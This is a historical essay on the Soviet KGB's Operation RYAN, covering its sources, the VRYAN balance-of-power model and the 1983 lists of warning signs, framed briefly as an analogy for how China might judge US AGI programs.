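# Operation RYAN: the Soviet search for signs of an American first strike, and what it suggests about Chinese views of US AGI programs

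## The nuclear standoff of the early 1980s and the evidence about RYAN

Operation RYAN was a Soviet intelligence effort of the 1980s to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and its NATO allies. The name abbreviates the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", *raketno-yadernoye napadenie*. Yuri Andropov, then chairman of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, ordered it in 1981. The CIA historian Fischer (1997) writes in *A Cold War Conundrum* that the Soviet intelligence services went on alert that year and at the same time began a new program to collect signs of American intentions early enough to give warning.

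The United States was not planning such an attack. Historians study RYAN largely because the search may have made war more likely. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, described a "vicious circle" in which officers abroad sent alarming reports that they did not believe, and headquarters became alarmed and asked for more. A government that expects an attack has a reason to strike first. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), concluded that in 1983 the United States may have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". How much Soviet leaders really feared an attack is still disputed.

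The RYAN case is relevant to the current rivalry between the United States and China over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. A government that expects AGI to give its rival a decisive advantage faces a problem similar to the KGB's. It must judge from outside, using ambiguous signs, how close the rival is to AGI and what the rival intends to do.

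### First strikes and early warning

By the late 1970s the Soviet Union had more than 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons, and the United States had a comparable arsenal. Peace between them depended on the threat of retaliation, since neither government could gain by attacking if the other could still hit back. A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's ability to retaliate by hitting its missiles, bombers and submarines before it can use them. A decapitation strike is a first strike aimed at leaders and command posts, so that nobody is left to order the launch of any missiles that survive. Soviet leaders had grounds to worry about a decapitation strike, because probably no more than three Soviet politicians could authorize the use of nuclear weapons, according to an estimate by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board.

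A preemptive strike is an attack launched in the belief that the other side is about to attack. That belief can be wrong, so a false warning can be as dangerous as a missed one. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones 2013) recounts an American false alarm. At three in the morning on November 9, 1979, a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation, and waited for confirmation before calling him.

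Radars and satellites give warning of a missile attack after launch. A missile fired from the American continent needed about thirty minutes to reach the Soviet Union, and missiles based in Europe would need far less. RYAN was an attempt to get warning days before an attack, from signs that Western governments had decided on war or were preparing for it. In its instructions of February 1983, the KGB gave the purpose as a longer "period of anticipation" in which the Soviet Union could take "retaliatory measures".

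The National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington that collects declassified documents, takes the KGB's phrase about retaliation to mean a preemptive strike. Fischer, in an essay for Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, reaches the same view from the logic of the alert. This reading is reasonable but not conclusive, because most Soviet bombers and submarines needed hours or days to get ready, and commanders with a week's notice could have dispersed them without firing anything.

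### Andropov, the intelligence services and the end of détente

The KGB was both a secret police force and a foreign intelligence service. Vladimir Kryuchkov headed its foreign branch, the First Chief Directorate, which worked through stations abroad called residencies, usually inside Soviet embassies. The GRU, the Soviet military's intelligence arm, had its own residencies. The East German Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, under Erich Mielke, was the allied service most useful to Moscow. Its foreign intelligence branch, run by Markus Wolf, had agents inside NATO headquarters.

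Andropov, who had ordered RYAN, became General Secretary of the Communist Party, and so leader of the country, after Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982. He held the post until his own death in February 1984. For those fifteen months he was also the chief reader of RYAN's results, which made him the link between the search and the decision to use nuclear weapons. Anatoly Dobrynin, the longtime Soviet ambassador in Washington, served under five general secretaries and later wrote that Andropov was probably the only one who thought an attack could come at any moment.

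Détente, the easing of East–West relations in the 1970s, broke down between 1979 and 1983. In December 1979 Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and NATO decided to station Pershing II ballistic missiles and cruise missiles in Western Europe to counter the Soviet SS-20. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range weapons. In 1980 Carter signed PD-59, a new directive on nuclear strategy, which Soviet military intelligence interpreted as preparation for a sudden strike. Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 and announced a large military buildup, while the US Navy tested Soviet defenses with exercises near the Soviet coast. In March 1983 Reagan gave his "evil empire" speech and proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a defense against missiles. Andropov accused Washington of seeking a first-strike capability. On September 1 a Soviet fighter shot down KAL 007, a Korean airliner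 that had strayed into Soviet airspace. By then Europeans were talking of a "Cold War II", as Fischer notes in *The 1983 War Scare in US-Soviet Relations*, an article for the CIA's classified journal. In late September Andropov declared that events had dispelled any illusion that Reagan's policy might improve.

### RYAN from 1979 to 1989

The preparatory work began under Carter, so RYAN cannot have been only a response to Reagan. American intelligence documents can be slightly confusing about its history because they use "VRYAN" for both a KGB computer program and the whole collection effort. The VRYAN model was the program that scored Soviet power against American power, while RYAN was the much larger collection effort.

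- 1979: The KGB put the VRYAN model on line. In the same year, according to Schaefer and colleagues, a KGB research institute began work on ways to get advance notice of a Western first strike.
- March 25, 1981: Andropov told KGB officers in a secret speech that foreign intelligence must not miss enemy preparations for a nuclear strike.
- May 25, 1981: Andropov repeated the order at a major KGB conference, with Brezhnev in the room.
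- November 1981: A special KGB unit reached its deadline for drawing up instructions for the residencies. It had asked for more time, and some officers in the field blamed the rush for what they considered poorly conceived requirements.
- 1982: KGB headquarters sent formal instructions to its officers in the United States and, within a month, a shorter version to Western Europe.
- November 1982: Residencies in at least two countries went on alert when Brezhnev died and stayed on alert until his funeral. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board took this as a sign that Moscow feared an attack during the change of leader.
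- February 1983: Residencies in NATO countries received a "permanent operational assignment" to uncover preparations for a nuclear attack.
- November 1983: NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in releasing nuclear weapons, and Moscow ordered its residencies to look for signs of a real attack.
- July 1984: Viktor Chebrikov, by then KGB chairman, created a RYAN division inside the First Chief Directorate. The KGB set aside 300 posts for the work, and the new division had 50 officers.
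- February 15, 1985: Mielke's Order 1/85 directed the entire Stasi to watch for a surprise nuclear attack.
- August 1986 to April 1989: The KGB sent monthly RYAN summaries to East Berlin. The one for September 1987, under a title about signs of a sudden nuclear attack, covered plans to eliminate NATO's intermediate-range missiles.
- Summer 1989: The KGB's foreign intelligence leaders still ranked RYAN third among their collection priorities.

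Historians disagree about whether RYAN declined after 1983. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that RYAN had lost its urgency by the middle of 1984, and that by early 1985 KGB officers no longer took the threat of surprise attack seriously. Fischer objects, in his essay for Schaefer and colleagues, that RYAN was expanding at that time, and that Gordievsky, who reported the decline, was no longer well placed to see KGB cables. The two accounts are partly compatible, because officers can stop believing in a threat while their organization keeps hiring people to look for it. The monthly summaries, which continued through the thaw under Mikhail Gorbachev, are consistent with that reading.

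### Four bodies of evidence

Most of the KGB's central files remain closed in Moscow. Some historians have dismissed the writing on the war scare, the period of Soviet alarm that peaked in 1983 and 1984, as an "echo chamber" in which authors cite one another on the same few documents. Jones reports this complaint and partly accepts it. Knowledge of RYAN comes mainly from four collections, which overlap less than they once did.

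Gordievsky supplied the earliest evidence about RYAN. He worked in the KGB's London residency while secretly serving British intelligence, and escaped from Moscow in 1985. In 1991, he and the historian Christopher Andrew published a volume of KGB instructions. The key document is the February 1983 assignment, which lists twenty tasks. The book reproduces only its first page in facsimile and gives the rest in English translation, so readers cannot check most of the text against a Russian original. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former chief of the Soviet General Staff, called Gordievsky's accounts "self-serving falsifications".

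There are still good reasons to trust Gordievsky, at least about what Moscow ordered. British officers debriefed him some 150 times and found no significant inaccuracies, according to a passage by Fischer that Jones quotes. Kryuchkov also told Wolf in October 1983 that some KGB officers abroad had to report on the subject every two weeks, the same interval as in Gordievsky's document. East German note-takers recorded the remark eight years before the book appeared. Gordievsky is a weaker witness to what the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, believed, because he was in London and depended on cables and talks with colleagues.

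For a long time Gordievsky was also the main source for Andropov's speech of May 1981. In 2018 the National Security Archive published the text from the KGB archive in Ukraine, together with the March speech and later orders in which Chebrikov repeated Andropov's formula almost word for word. These papers establish that the order existed, when Andropov gave it, and that Brezhnev heard it, but they do not confirm every detail. In the May speech Andropov never used the name RYAN and did not mention joint work by the KGB and the GRU, which Andrew and Gordievsky had described. The KGB's annual report for 1981, from another archive, also refers to measures against a "sudden outbreak of war" without naming the operation. Andropov was urging his officers to work harder, so the speech is not the best guide to what he thought in private.

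The Stasi files are the richest source on how RYAN operated. The German agency that keeps them put a large batch online in 2013, and Schaefer and colleagues published 233 pages in translation, including a KGB catalog of 292 warning signs. The files also show that the May 1981 conference covered a range of possible "surprises", including espionage, terrorism and economic trouble. Gordievsky had left the impression that it dealt only with nuclear attack.

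These documents are limited by their timing, because East Germany began collecting intelligence for RYAN in earnest only in 1985. Most of them do not cover Able Archer. Wolf's service destroyed the bulk of its records shortly before German unification. When the documents were published, no RYAN report had been found from November 1983, the month that most interests historians.

Specialists disagree about some of the dates and attributions in this material. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Jones dates a conversation between Andropov and Mielke to July 1981, while Fischer dates it to May. Andropov said in that conversation that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one, so the date determines whether he said this in the same month as his speech to the KGB conference. Sources also disagree about who said in August 1984 that the warning signs needed revising. Jones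 attributes the remark to Lev Shapkin, a senior KGB officer, while the National Security Archive attributes it to Wolf. If Shapkin said it, doubts about the signs had reached the KGB's own leadership.

The PFIAB report is the fullest American account. The board, a panel of outsiders that advises the president on the work of the intelligence agencies, took up the war scare because Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots wrote to it and to the director of the CIA in January 1989. Perroots, who was retiring as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, had been the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Forces in Europe during Able Archer, and he wrote that the agencies had never dealt adequately with the episode. The board, under Anne Armstrong, read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. Nina Stewart, its acting executive director, reportedly did most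 of the writing, and the report went to President George H. W. Bush in February 1990.

The report then stayed secret for 25 years. The journalist Don Oberdorfer mentioned its existence in a 1991 book, and the National Security Archive requested its release in 2004. One agency, still unnamed, held up the request until the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which rules on such disputes, released most of the text in October 2015. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) calls the report the only study written with access to all US intelligence files on the events of that autumn. The censors still withhold nearly all the signals intelligence, much of Britain's role, and several of the Soviet military moves during Able Archer.

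They also blacked out the names of many sources, which makes it hard to judge how many independent witnesses support a given claim. The board's description of the VRYAN model, for instance, rests largely on reporting that reached Washington in 1987, and the public cannot see where that reporting came from. Gordievsky was one of the board's sources, so where the two agree, they do not independently confirm each other. The board interviewed no Soviet officials and recommended that the government do so while it had the chance. It called its account a "plausible interpretation" of incomplete evidence, but it was also arguing a position. The first half of the report attacks American analysts for having been too sure, in 1984, that the Soviet fear was propaganda.

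## Why Soviet leaders thought a surprise attack possible, and how a computer scored the danger

When Andropov launched the search in 1981, the KGB had no evidence that anyone in Washington had decided to attack. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, KGB analysts who studied American strategy assumed that the United States might be inclined to launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive, overall superiority. They also thought that American governments were seeking superiority, and by the early 1980s they feared that the attempt was working. On those assumptions, a large enough shift in the balance of power was a warning of war even without visible preparations for an attack.

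Soviet officials had good evidence that their country was falling behind, and fair evidence that Washington wanted a lead. They had much weaker evidence that a stronger United States would start a nuclear war, and Andropov himself sometimes doubted that it would.

### The balance turns against Moscow

Soviet officials judged their country's position by the "correlation of forces", the overall balance of military, economic and political power. Fischer quotes the scholar Vernon Aspaturian, who explained that the correlation was supposed to reflect social and historical processes that government policy could alter only at the margin. This idea was reassuring in the 1970s, because Marxists had made gains in Indochina, Angola, Ethiopia and Nicaragua, and party theorists held that history had produced the trend and would sustain it. It became less so once the trend reversed, because it implied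 that Soviet policy could do little to restore the old position.

By 1981 the reversal was clear. The Soviet army was stuck in Afghanistan, Cuba was draining Soviet funds, and friendly governments in Angola and Nicaragua faced armed opponents backed by the United States. Early that year the KGB's foreign intelligence branch used a computer program to estimate world trends and concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. According to Fischer, the estimate was a long-range forecast, but the Politburo responded as if it were an emergency. His source is a 1995 newspaper article by William T. Lee, so the public evidence for the estimate is thin, though it fits the board's account of the VRYAN model.

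The mood inside the KGB was similar. In February 1981 Kryuchkov told a group of mid-level officers that the world situation was bad and getting worse, and that poor harvests, bad planning and a lack of discipline had weakened the Soviet economy. A group of technocrats reportedly persuaded Andropov that the country would keep falling behind in economic power and science. Many of the KGB's senior specialists on the United States had serious reservations about some of Andropov's views. Even so, the board found that officers at headquarters generally agreed the United States might strike if its overall strength became markedly greater than the Soviet Union's, and many officers thought events were heading that way.

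The technological gap worried the armed forces as well. After Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, told an American journalist that small children in the United States played with computers while the Soviet Defense Ministry did not have one in every office. In Fischer's account, Ogarkov said the Soviet Union could not catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution, and wondered whether that was possible without a political revolution.

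### What PD-59 and the new missiles seemed to mean

In the late 1970s the United States announced plans for the MX land-based missile, the D-5 submarine missile and a stealth bomber, all of which looked highly lethal against missile silos and other hardened targets. A country that only wants to deter an attack can threaten cities, and hitting a city does not require great accuracy. Missiles that can destroy silos are most useful to the side that fires first, because the silos may be empty by the time a retaliatory strike arrives. According to sensitive reporting that the board saw, Soviet analysts therefore concluded that the United States meant the new systems as a first-strike force.

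They interpreted PD-59 in the same way. Carter's directive concerned how the United States would fight a nuclear war if it had to. In October 1980 the GRU prepared a secret document for its chief, General Ivashutin, describing PD-59 as a "new nuclear strategy" meant to make American forces readier to deliver "a sudden preemptive strike" on the Soviet Union and its allies. It also accused Washington of trying to tip a balance that had been roughly equal. The GRU was inferring intent from readiness, which is weak evidence because forces that can act quickly after an attack can also act quickly without one.

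Kryuchkov evidently agreed with the GRU. In a secret speech in late 1980, he said that the party had told its intelligence services not to overlook the possibility of an American missile attack. Andropov was therefore acting on a concern already circulating when he issued his orders the following spring.

The concern had some basis. The historian Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders never expected an attack in 1983, but he also writes that American programs appeared "with good reason" to be designed for fighting and winning a nuclear war. After Reagan proposed a missile defense, Warsaw Pact leaders could imagine accurate American missiles destroying most of the Soviet arsenal and the defense stopping the rest.

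Americans reasoned about the Soviet Union in much the same way. Supporters of Reagan's buildup wanted to close what they called a "window of vulnerability" in the mid-1980s. According to Fischer, they believed Moscow might use a temporary advantage for nuclear blackmail or perhaps even an attack. Officials in both capitals thus saw the other side's superiority as a cause of war, and each side's effort to avoid falling behind looked to the other like an attempt to get ahead.

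### Andropov's speeches of March and May 1981

Andropov set out the new task on March 25, 1981, in the secret speech to KGB officers. He said that the worsening of the international situation had never been so plain since the Second World War, and he cited a party report that accused "the imperialists" of speeding up preparations for war. He argued that a nuclear attacker tries to disable as many vital installations as possible with one strike, so the side that knows more about its enemy's plans gains an advantage long before any missile lands. A contest between intelligence services therefore comes before the war, and the KGB had to win it. In the translation published by the National Security Archive, the KGB's objective was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike, or "the real risk of the outbreak of war".

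On May 25, with Brezhnev present, Andropov repeated this formula almost exactly. He added that the leadership needed "concrete information about all important details" of the enemy's military preparations, not just a general picture. He also asked for a new approach to analysis. In the board's more alarming version, Andropov declared that the Reagan administration was actively preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible.

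The order was worded as if there were certainly preparations to find. Officers were told not to miss them, but were not told to establish whether they existed. An officer could therefore fail by overlooking a sign, but hardly by reporting too many.

On May 12, between the two speeches, Andropov, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko and Defense Minister Dmitry Ustinov sent the Politburo a pessimistic joint assessment of Reagan's policies. Fischer, who takes the episode from Dobrynin's memoirs, notes that the Politburo adopted the assessment as its official view but kept seeking a dialogue and a summit meeting. This suggests that the leaders saw an attack as a risk to guard against and did not consider it imminent.

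Andropov's speeches to the KGB had described war as a real risk, but some Soviet allies heard a stronger message. Andropov lobbied the Czechoslovak interior minister, Obzina, in person and expressed disappointment with Prague's first response. Obzina then gave the Czechoslovak Politburo an emotional presentation in which he said that the American threat would sooner or later result in a surprise nuclear attack.

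### The memory of June 1941

Andropov's order not to miss the enemy's preparations recalled the worst failure in Soviet history, when Germany invaded in June 1941 (Operation Barbarossa) and caught the Soviet army unprepared. Stalin had received detailed and timely warnings. Barton Whaley's study of the episode lists more than 80. Stalin dismissed them because he assumed that Hitler would first issue an ultimatum and would not fight on two fronts, and because German deception made the buildup in Poland look like preparation for an invasion of Britain. Fischer classes 1941 as a failure of analysis because Soviet agents had collected the intelligence needed.

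Members of Andropov's generation had lived through the German invasion of 1941 at the start of their political careers, and most of the senior commanders of the 1980s had come of age during the war. When Dobrynin asked Marshal Akhromeyev for a briefing on military planning, Akhromeyev replied that Soviet doctrine could be summed up as "1941 shall not be repeated". KGB officers born around the time of the war or later knew it mainly as history. Fischer suggests this may explain why Gordievsky and Yuri Shvets, another KGB officer who wrote a memoir, reported great urgency in Moscow while discounting the threat themselves.

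Stalin had interpreted the evidence of a coming German invasion optimistically in 1941. Fischer thinks Stalin's successors may have decided to err in the other direction, which would explain why RYAN relied openly on worst-case assessment. He also finds it plausible, though impossible to prove, that the KGB wanted to protect its reputation, because Stalin had blamed the intelligence services for a disaster that was his own fault. Fischer allows that officials sometimes invoked 1941 to manipulate their leaders, though this could work only because the memory of the invasion was strong.

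The lesson applied poorly to nuclear weapons. In 1941 a false alarm would probably have done far less harm than the surprise attack did, but by 1981 it could have been just as disastrous. A method designed only to avoid missing an attack does not account for the danger of false alarms.

### Eight minutes to Moscow

During a command exercise in 1972, Soviet leaders heard an estimate that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet people and destroy 85 percent of the country's industry, according to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009). Until the second half of the 1970s, however, Soviet planners do not seem to have worried much about an attack without warning. They expected a political crisis to lead to conventional fighting and then to nuclear war, and they organized their forces assuming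 they would have several days to prepare.

A sudden attack would have caught much of the Soviet arsenal on the ground or in port. None of the long-range bombers stood ready on a runway. Only about 15 to 18 percent of the missile submarines were on patrol or on their way to their patrol areas, and Soviet spies in the US Navy had revealed how well the Americans could track the submarines. But American intelligence estimated that 95 percent of the missiles in silos, carrying about 4,500 weapons, could launch within several minutes. In exercises, some crews fired within three minutes of the order, but they knew that an order was coming.

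Much of the Soviet ability to retaliate therefore depended on having enough warning to launch these missiles before American warheads hit them. Before the early 1980s, Soviet radars could probably give about 13 minutes of warning against land-based American missiles and between 5 and 15 minutes against missiles from submarines. New long-range radars, completed in 1981, and satellites that covered all the American missile fields by 1983 raised these figures to about 30 minutes for land-based missiles and a little over 15 for submarine missiles aimed at Moscow. In late 1983, the first Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany. The Soviets calculated that these missiles cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to about 8 minutes.

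The board estimated that after confirming an attack, Soviet leaders would in most circumstances have no more than ten minutes to confer, agree and give orders, possibly while moving to an underground command post. Only they could release the codes that unlocked the missiles, so if they died or hesitated, the missiles would probably not be launched. When time was shortest, the general secretary could have to decide alone, and three general secretaries died in office from 1982 to 1985.

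The figure of 8 minutes assumes that a Pershing II could reach Moscow. The United States gave the missile's range as 1,800 kilometers, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites in West Germany. Warsaw Pact sources said it had a range of 2,500 kilometers, an accuracy of 30 meters and a warhead that could penetrate the earth before exploding. Such a missile would have suited a decapitation strike, because it could have destroyed command bunkers around Moscow almost without warning. Andropov was more careful in January 1983, when he told the West German politician Hans-Jochen Vogel that the missiles could reach "our territory" in close to six minutes. That was true of the western Soviet Union whichever range was correct.

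If the American figure was right, Soviet planners were preparing for a more dangerous missile than the real one. They may have believed their higher estimate, or they may have chosen to plan for the worse case. The public evidence does not settle which, and the higher figure also suited Moscow's campaign against the deployment. Pershing II can help explain why the KGB called the work more urgent in February 1983, when its instructions emphasized the missile's short flight time. But the missiles arrived more than two years after Andropov's speeches, too late to explain why RYAN began.

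Soviet commanders took practical steps in secret, which makes the steps hard to dismiss as propaganda. In 1980 the navy required submarines on duty to be able to launch within three hours instead of four, and by the mid-1980s they could launch within 20 minutes. In May 1981 it ordered submarines under repair to be ready within 48 hours, down from eight days. Lower-ranking navy officials considered the new times unrealistic. These measures are good evidence that commanders worried about being caught unprepared, and US naval exercises near Soviet territory had made them more worried. The measures do not show that anyone expected an attack on a particular date.

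Soviet military doctrine made the vulnerability more dangerous. Soviet writings consistently held that the side that launched massed nuclear strikes first would have an overwhelming advantage, and in Soviet exercises the country's forces regularly preempted an imminent NATO nuclear attack. A military text in the files of the CIA (1974) calls it "extremely important" to estimate the results of preemption in numbers, and distinguishes a preemptive strike with 70 to 80 percent of the available weapons from one with 20 to 30 percent. The text deals with battlefield war, including artillery and tanks, so it is evidence of how officers calculated but not of a plan to attack American territory. Still, an officer trained this way would have found it hard to wait for proof once he believed an attack was coming.

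### Andropov's "checkmate" remark

None of this shows that a superior United States would attack. In the summer of 1981 Andropov told Mielke that the Americans were preparing for war but did not want to start one. They were not building factories and palaces, he argued, just to see them destroyed. He thought they wanted military superiority so that they could put the Soviet Union in check and then declare checkmate without fighting. He added, "Maybe I am wrong." Miles cites the East German record of the conversation under the date July 11, 1981, which supports the later of the two dates that historians have given for it.

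On this account, American superiority was still a serious threat, but the danger was coercion. The Soviet Union would have to give way in one dispute after another because it could not risk a war. A government that fears this has reason to watch the balance of power closely, but much less reason to ask its officers abroad for signs that an attack is days away.

Miles uses the remark as evidence that Andropov trusted American leaders to understand the risks of nuclear war. He also cites a meeting of Warsaw Pact defense ministers in late 1983, who talked at length about the West pulling ahead but never considered that NATO might strike first. But Dobrynin recalled a very private conversation in which Andropov called Reagan unpredictable and said, "You should expect anything from him." The two remarks are compatible, since Andropov could have thought an attack unlikely but still possible enough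 to justify a large intelligence effort.

By January 1983 Andropov sounded less sure of the distinction between coercion and war. He told Warsaw Pact leaders that it was difficult to tell blackmail from "a genuine readiness to take the final step". He also worried about war by accident, and spoke to Vogel of a drunken American sergeant at the button. In June 1983, according to the National Security Archive's account of the US meeting notes, he warned the American envoy Averell Harriman four times about nuclear war through miscalculation. Better intelligence on American war plans would have given him little protection against an accident.

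### How the VRYAN model worked

The KGB had meanwhile built the assumption about superiority into a computer program called VRYAN. It developed the model in the mid-1970s to measure changes in the correlation of forces, and told the Politburo that technology had made the balance between the superpowers too complicated for the KGB to assess without such a tool. The Politburo approved. According to the board, the model's main purpose was to identify unstable situations in which a decline in Soviet power might tempt the United States to strike first.

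The program used a database of 40,000 elements, each weighted by its supposed importance. Military and economic specialists reportedly chose the elements from the factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, labor force, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo reportedly received assessments based on the model once a month.

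The VRYAN model fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and rated the Soviet Union against it. Its formula is not public, but in the simplest index of this kind, analysts give each country a value for every element, multiply each value by the element's weight, add up the results, and express one country's total as a percentage of the other's.

| Soviet score (United States = 100) | What the score meant |
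|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score that the model produced by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

Some KGB officers had at first expected technological progress to raise the score. Instead it fell, and by 1984 it was 15 points below the level the experts considered safe. The board's account does not explain how leaders were supposed to interpret a score between 40 and 60.

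The American value was always 100, so American growth appeared in the results as Soviet decline. Suppose, using rates invented for this example, that American power grows by 3 percent a year from 1984 and Soviet power by 1 percent. After *t* years the Soviet score is 45 × (1.01 ÷ 1.03)^*t*, which falls to 40 after about six years.

| Years after 1984 | American power (1984 = 100) | Soviet power on the same scale | Score |
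|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| 2 | 106.1 | 45.9 | 43.3 |
| 4 | 112.6 | 46.8 | 41.6 |
| 6 | 119.4 | 47.8 | 40.0 |

In this example the Soviet Union ends up about 6 percent stronger in absolute terms, and no American leader has become more hostile or considered an attack. The score still falls to the level at which the KGB would have called the country dangerously inferior, only because the American economy has grown faster than the Soviet one. If Soviet power had grown by 2 percent a year, the same decline would have taken about twelve years.

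The score was also sensitive to error. If the true figure was 45 and analysts overrated American power by one-eighth, the model would have produced 40. Errors of that size were easy to make when adding up missiles, harvests and political influence. The 40,000 elements included political factors, so some judgment of American intentions may have entered the total, but the thresholds that the board describes concern only relative power.

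The choice of factors is also a problem, because the labor force and natural resources can decide a war of several years, such as the one that began for the Soviet Union in 1941, but a nuclear exchange could be over in hours. Nuclear deterrence depends on how many warheads would survive to hit back. A country with 45 percent of its rival's overall power may therefore be able to deter an attack that a much stronger country with badly protected missiles might not.

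To estimate what the VRYAN model would have shown about nuclear forces, the board cited American computer simulations. These suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. The simulations are a loose guide to the model, because the board did not know its individual elements. That quarter, about 1,500 warheads, was too few for the Soviet war plan, but an American president would have had to expect them to land in the United States and on its allies.

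The board suspected that the numbers appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. They may have given great weight to a program that seemed scientific and reduced a confusing rivalry to one figure. Other officials had doubts about using computers in intelligence work. East German intelligence officers noted in 1984 how often earlier attempts had failed. Vadim Zagladin, a senior official in the party's International Department, noted in a 1985 memorandum that American systems had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and he thought Soviet leaders should be just as skeptical of their own systems.

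### What the public record leaves uncertain

The KGB may not have had one finished program of the kind the board describes. Miles argues from East European archives that RYAN's computer system was still a research project in 1983. The two accounts may concern different programs, one that scored the balance of power and another, still in development, that was meant to process signs of an attack. Their shared name would then have caused some of the confusion. Further evidence of a scoring program comes from an article in American files, which the National Security Archive connects with Able Archer. It mentions a Soviet method that had "cataloged and computerized" the correlation of forces. The archive thinks this may refer to a computer that Gordievsky said was in the Defense Ministry, which would make it a different machine from the KGB's.

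According to the report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, if the model's score fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. A further sentence ends with the claim that the Soviet Union "would launch a preemptive attack within a few weeks", but censors removed the beginning of that sentence, which is also missing from another released copy. The missing words might attribute the claim to a well-placed official or describe it as one source's speculation.

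The board did not treat the claim as established. It wrote that the model was apparently not tied to any military operational plans. The board also found no evidence of Politburo contingency plans based on the scores, and could not say how far the model influenced the Politburo's thinking. Its executive summary gives a stronger impression, describing the program as one that would warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far "that a preemptive Soviet attack might be justified".

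Two other items in the report suggest that Soviet officials connected relative decline with preemption. In August 1981 Brezhnev had the Warsaw Pact leaders sign a secret document about how the alliance would go to war. It covered likely Soviet responses to changes in the correlation of forces, and one of its scenarios was a Soviet strike to preempt an American surprise attack. The board also mentions a later intelligence report that many Soviet officials in Andropov's time were discussing a desperate preemptive strike to "level the playing field". The August document, at least as the board summarizes it, ties preemption to an American attack already under way or about to begin, which is a much more extreme situation than a low score.

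Later history is also evidence against an automatic rule, because Soviet power declined much further after 1984 and the Warsaw Pact broke up, yet no preemptive attack followed. No later scores are public, so nobody outside the Russian archives can say whether the score ever reached 40, or whether anyone was still reading the model's reports by then.

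## The list of warning signs and why it was biased toward alarm

The VRYAN model could show, at most, that the Soviet Union was becoming weak enough to tempt an attacker. To find out whether an attack was coming, the KGB depended on its officers abroad. It gave them lists of indicators, observable events that analysts had chosen in advance as signs of attack preparations. The two lists that matter most here are the twenty tasks attached to the February 1983 directive and a much longer catalog from 1984.

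Both lists include events that would very probably come before a nuclear war, but also events that happen in any large capital in an ordinary month. The KGB described many warning signs to its officers but told them almost nothing about what should reassure them.

### The directive of February 1983

On February 17, 1983, KGB headquarters told its residencies by telegram that RYAN was "now of particularly grave importance". Headquarters addressed the London copy to the residency's head, Arkadi Guk, under his cover name, Yermakov. Gordievsky smuggled the telegram out of the embassy in his pocket and handed it to his British contact, according to a book extract published by CrimeReads.

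RYAN had been a high priority in 1982, but not an overriding one. According to Fischer, the new orders required each head of residency to keep a "continual watch" with the entire operational staff. Residencies also had to redirect existing agents who might learn something relevant, recruit new ones, and put selected targets under surveillance.

The directive came with seven "immediate" tasks and thirteen "prospective" ones. According to the National Security Archive, some had deadlines in June or September 1983. By then officers were to find out where government leaders would go in a war, locate civil defense shelters, estimate blood banks' supplies, and report on the activities of church leaders. They had to start watching the government bodies and counterintelligence services that would be involved in a nuclear war at once. Other tasks concerned the people who would decide to use nuclear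 weapons, the depots that held them, lines of communication, and the heads of banks.

An attachment explained the theory behind the tasks. The KGB reasoned that even a secret decision to attack would require consultations among allies, orders to the forces and measures to protect governments, and that outsiders could detect some of this. It assumed that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision and the order to strike. The attachment also described the five DEFCON levels, the American scale of military readiness. The archive considers this account of how NATO would go to war thorough and accurate.

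The theory made sense for a war that NATO governments decided on together. It applied less well to a surprise attack by the United States alone, because most American land-based missiles stood ready at all times, and a president could have ordered their launch without consulting allies or opening shelters. The watch was therefore most likely to detect an attack preceded by visible preparations. Routine reports could also be two weeks apart, which was longer than the assumed warning time, although headquarters wanted urgent news "without delay".

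The KGB expected NATO to prepare its attack in great secrecy, "under the guise of maneuvers, training, etc." This fear was reasonable, since Soviet forces had used exercises to prepare the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. But NATO held large exercises every year, and an officer who took the warning seriously could no longer accept an exercise as an innocent explanation for unusual troop movements.

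### The catalog of 1984

By October 1983 a KGB research institute had filled seven binders with possible signs of an attack. Kryuchkov mentioned the binders that month, but their contents are not public. The fullest list available is the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), which survives in a German translation. East Germany's foreign intelligence branch passed it to another Stasi department on August 27, 1984.

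That was nine months after Able Archer, so the catalog cannot show exactly what officers were looking for during the exercise. They had the February tasks, and perhaps other material from the binders. The catalog is better evidence of how the KGB thought about warning, and of the faults that remained after several years of work.

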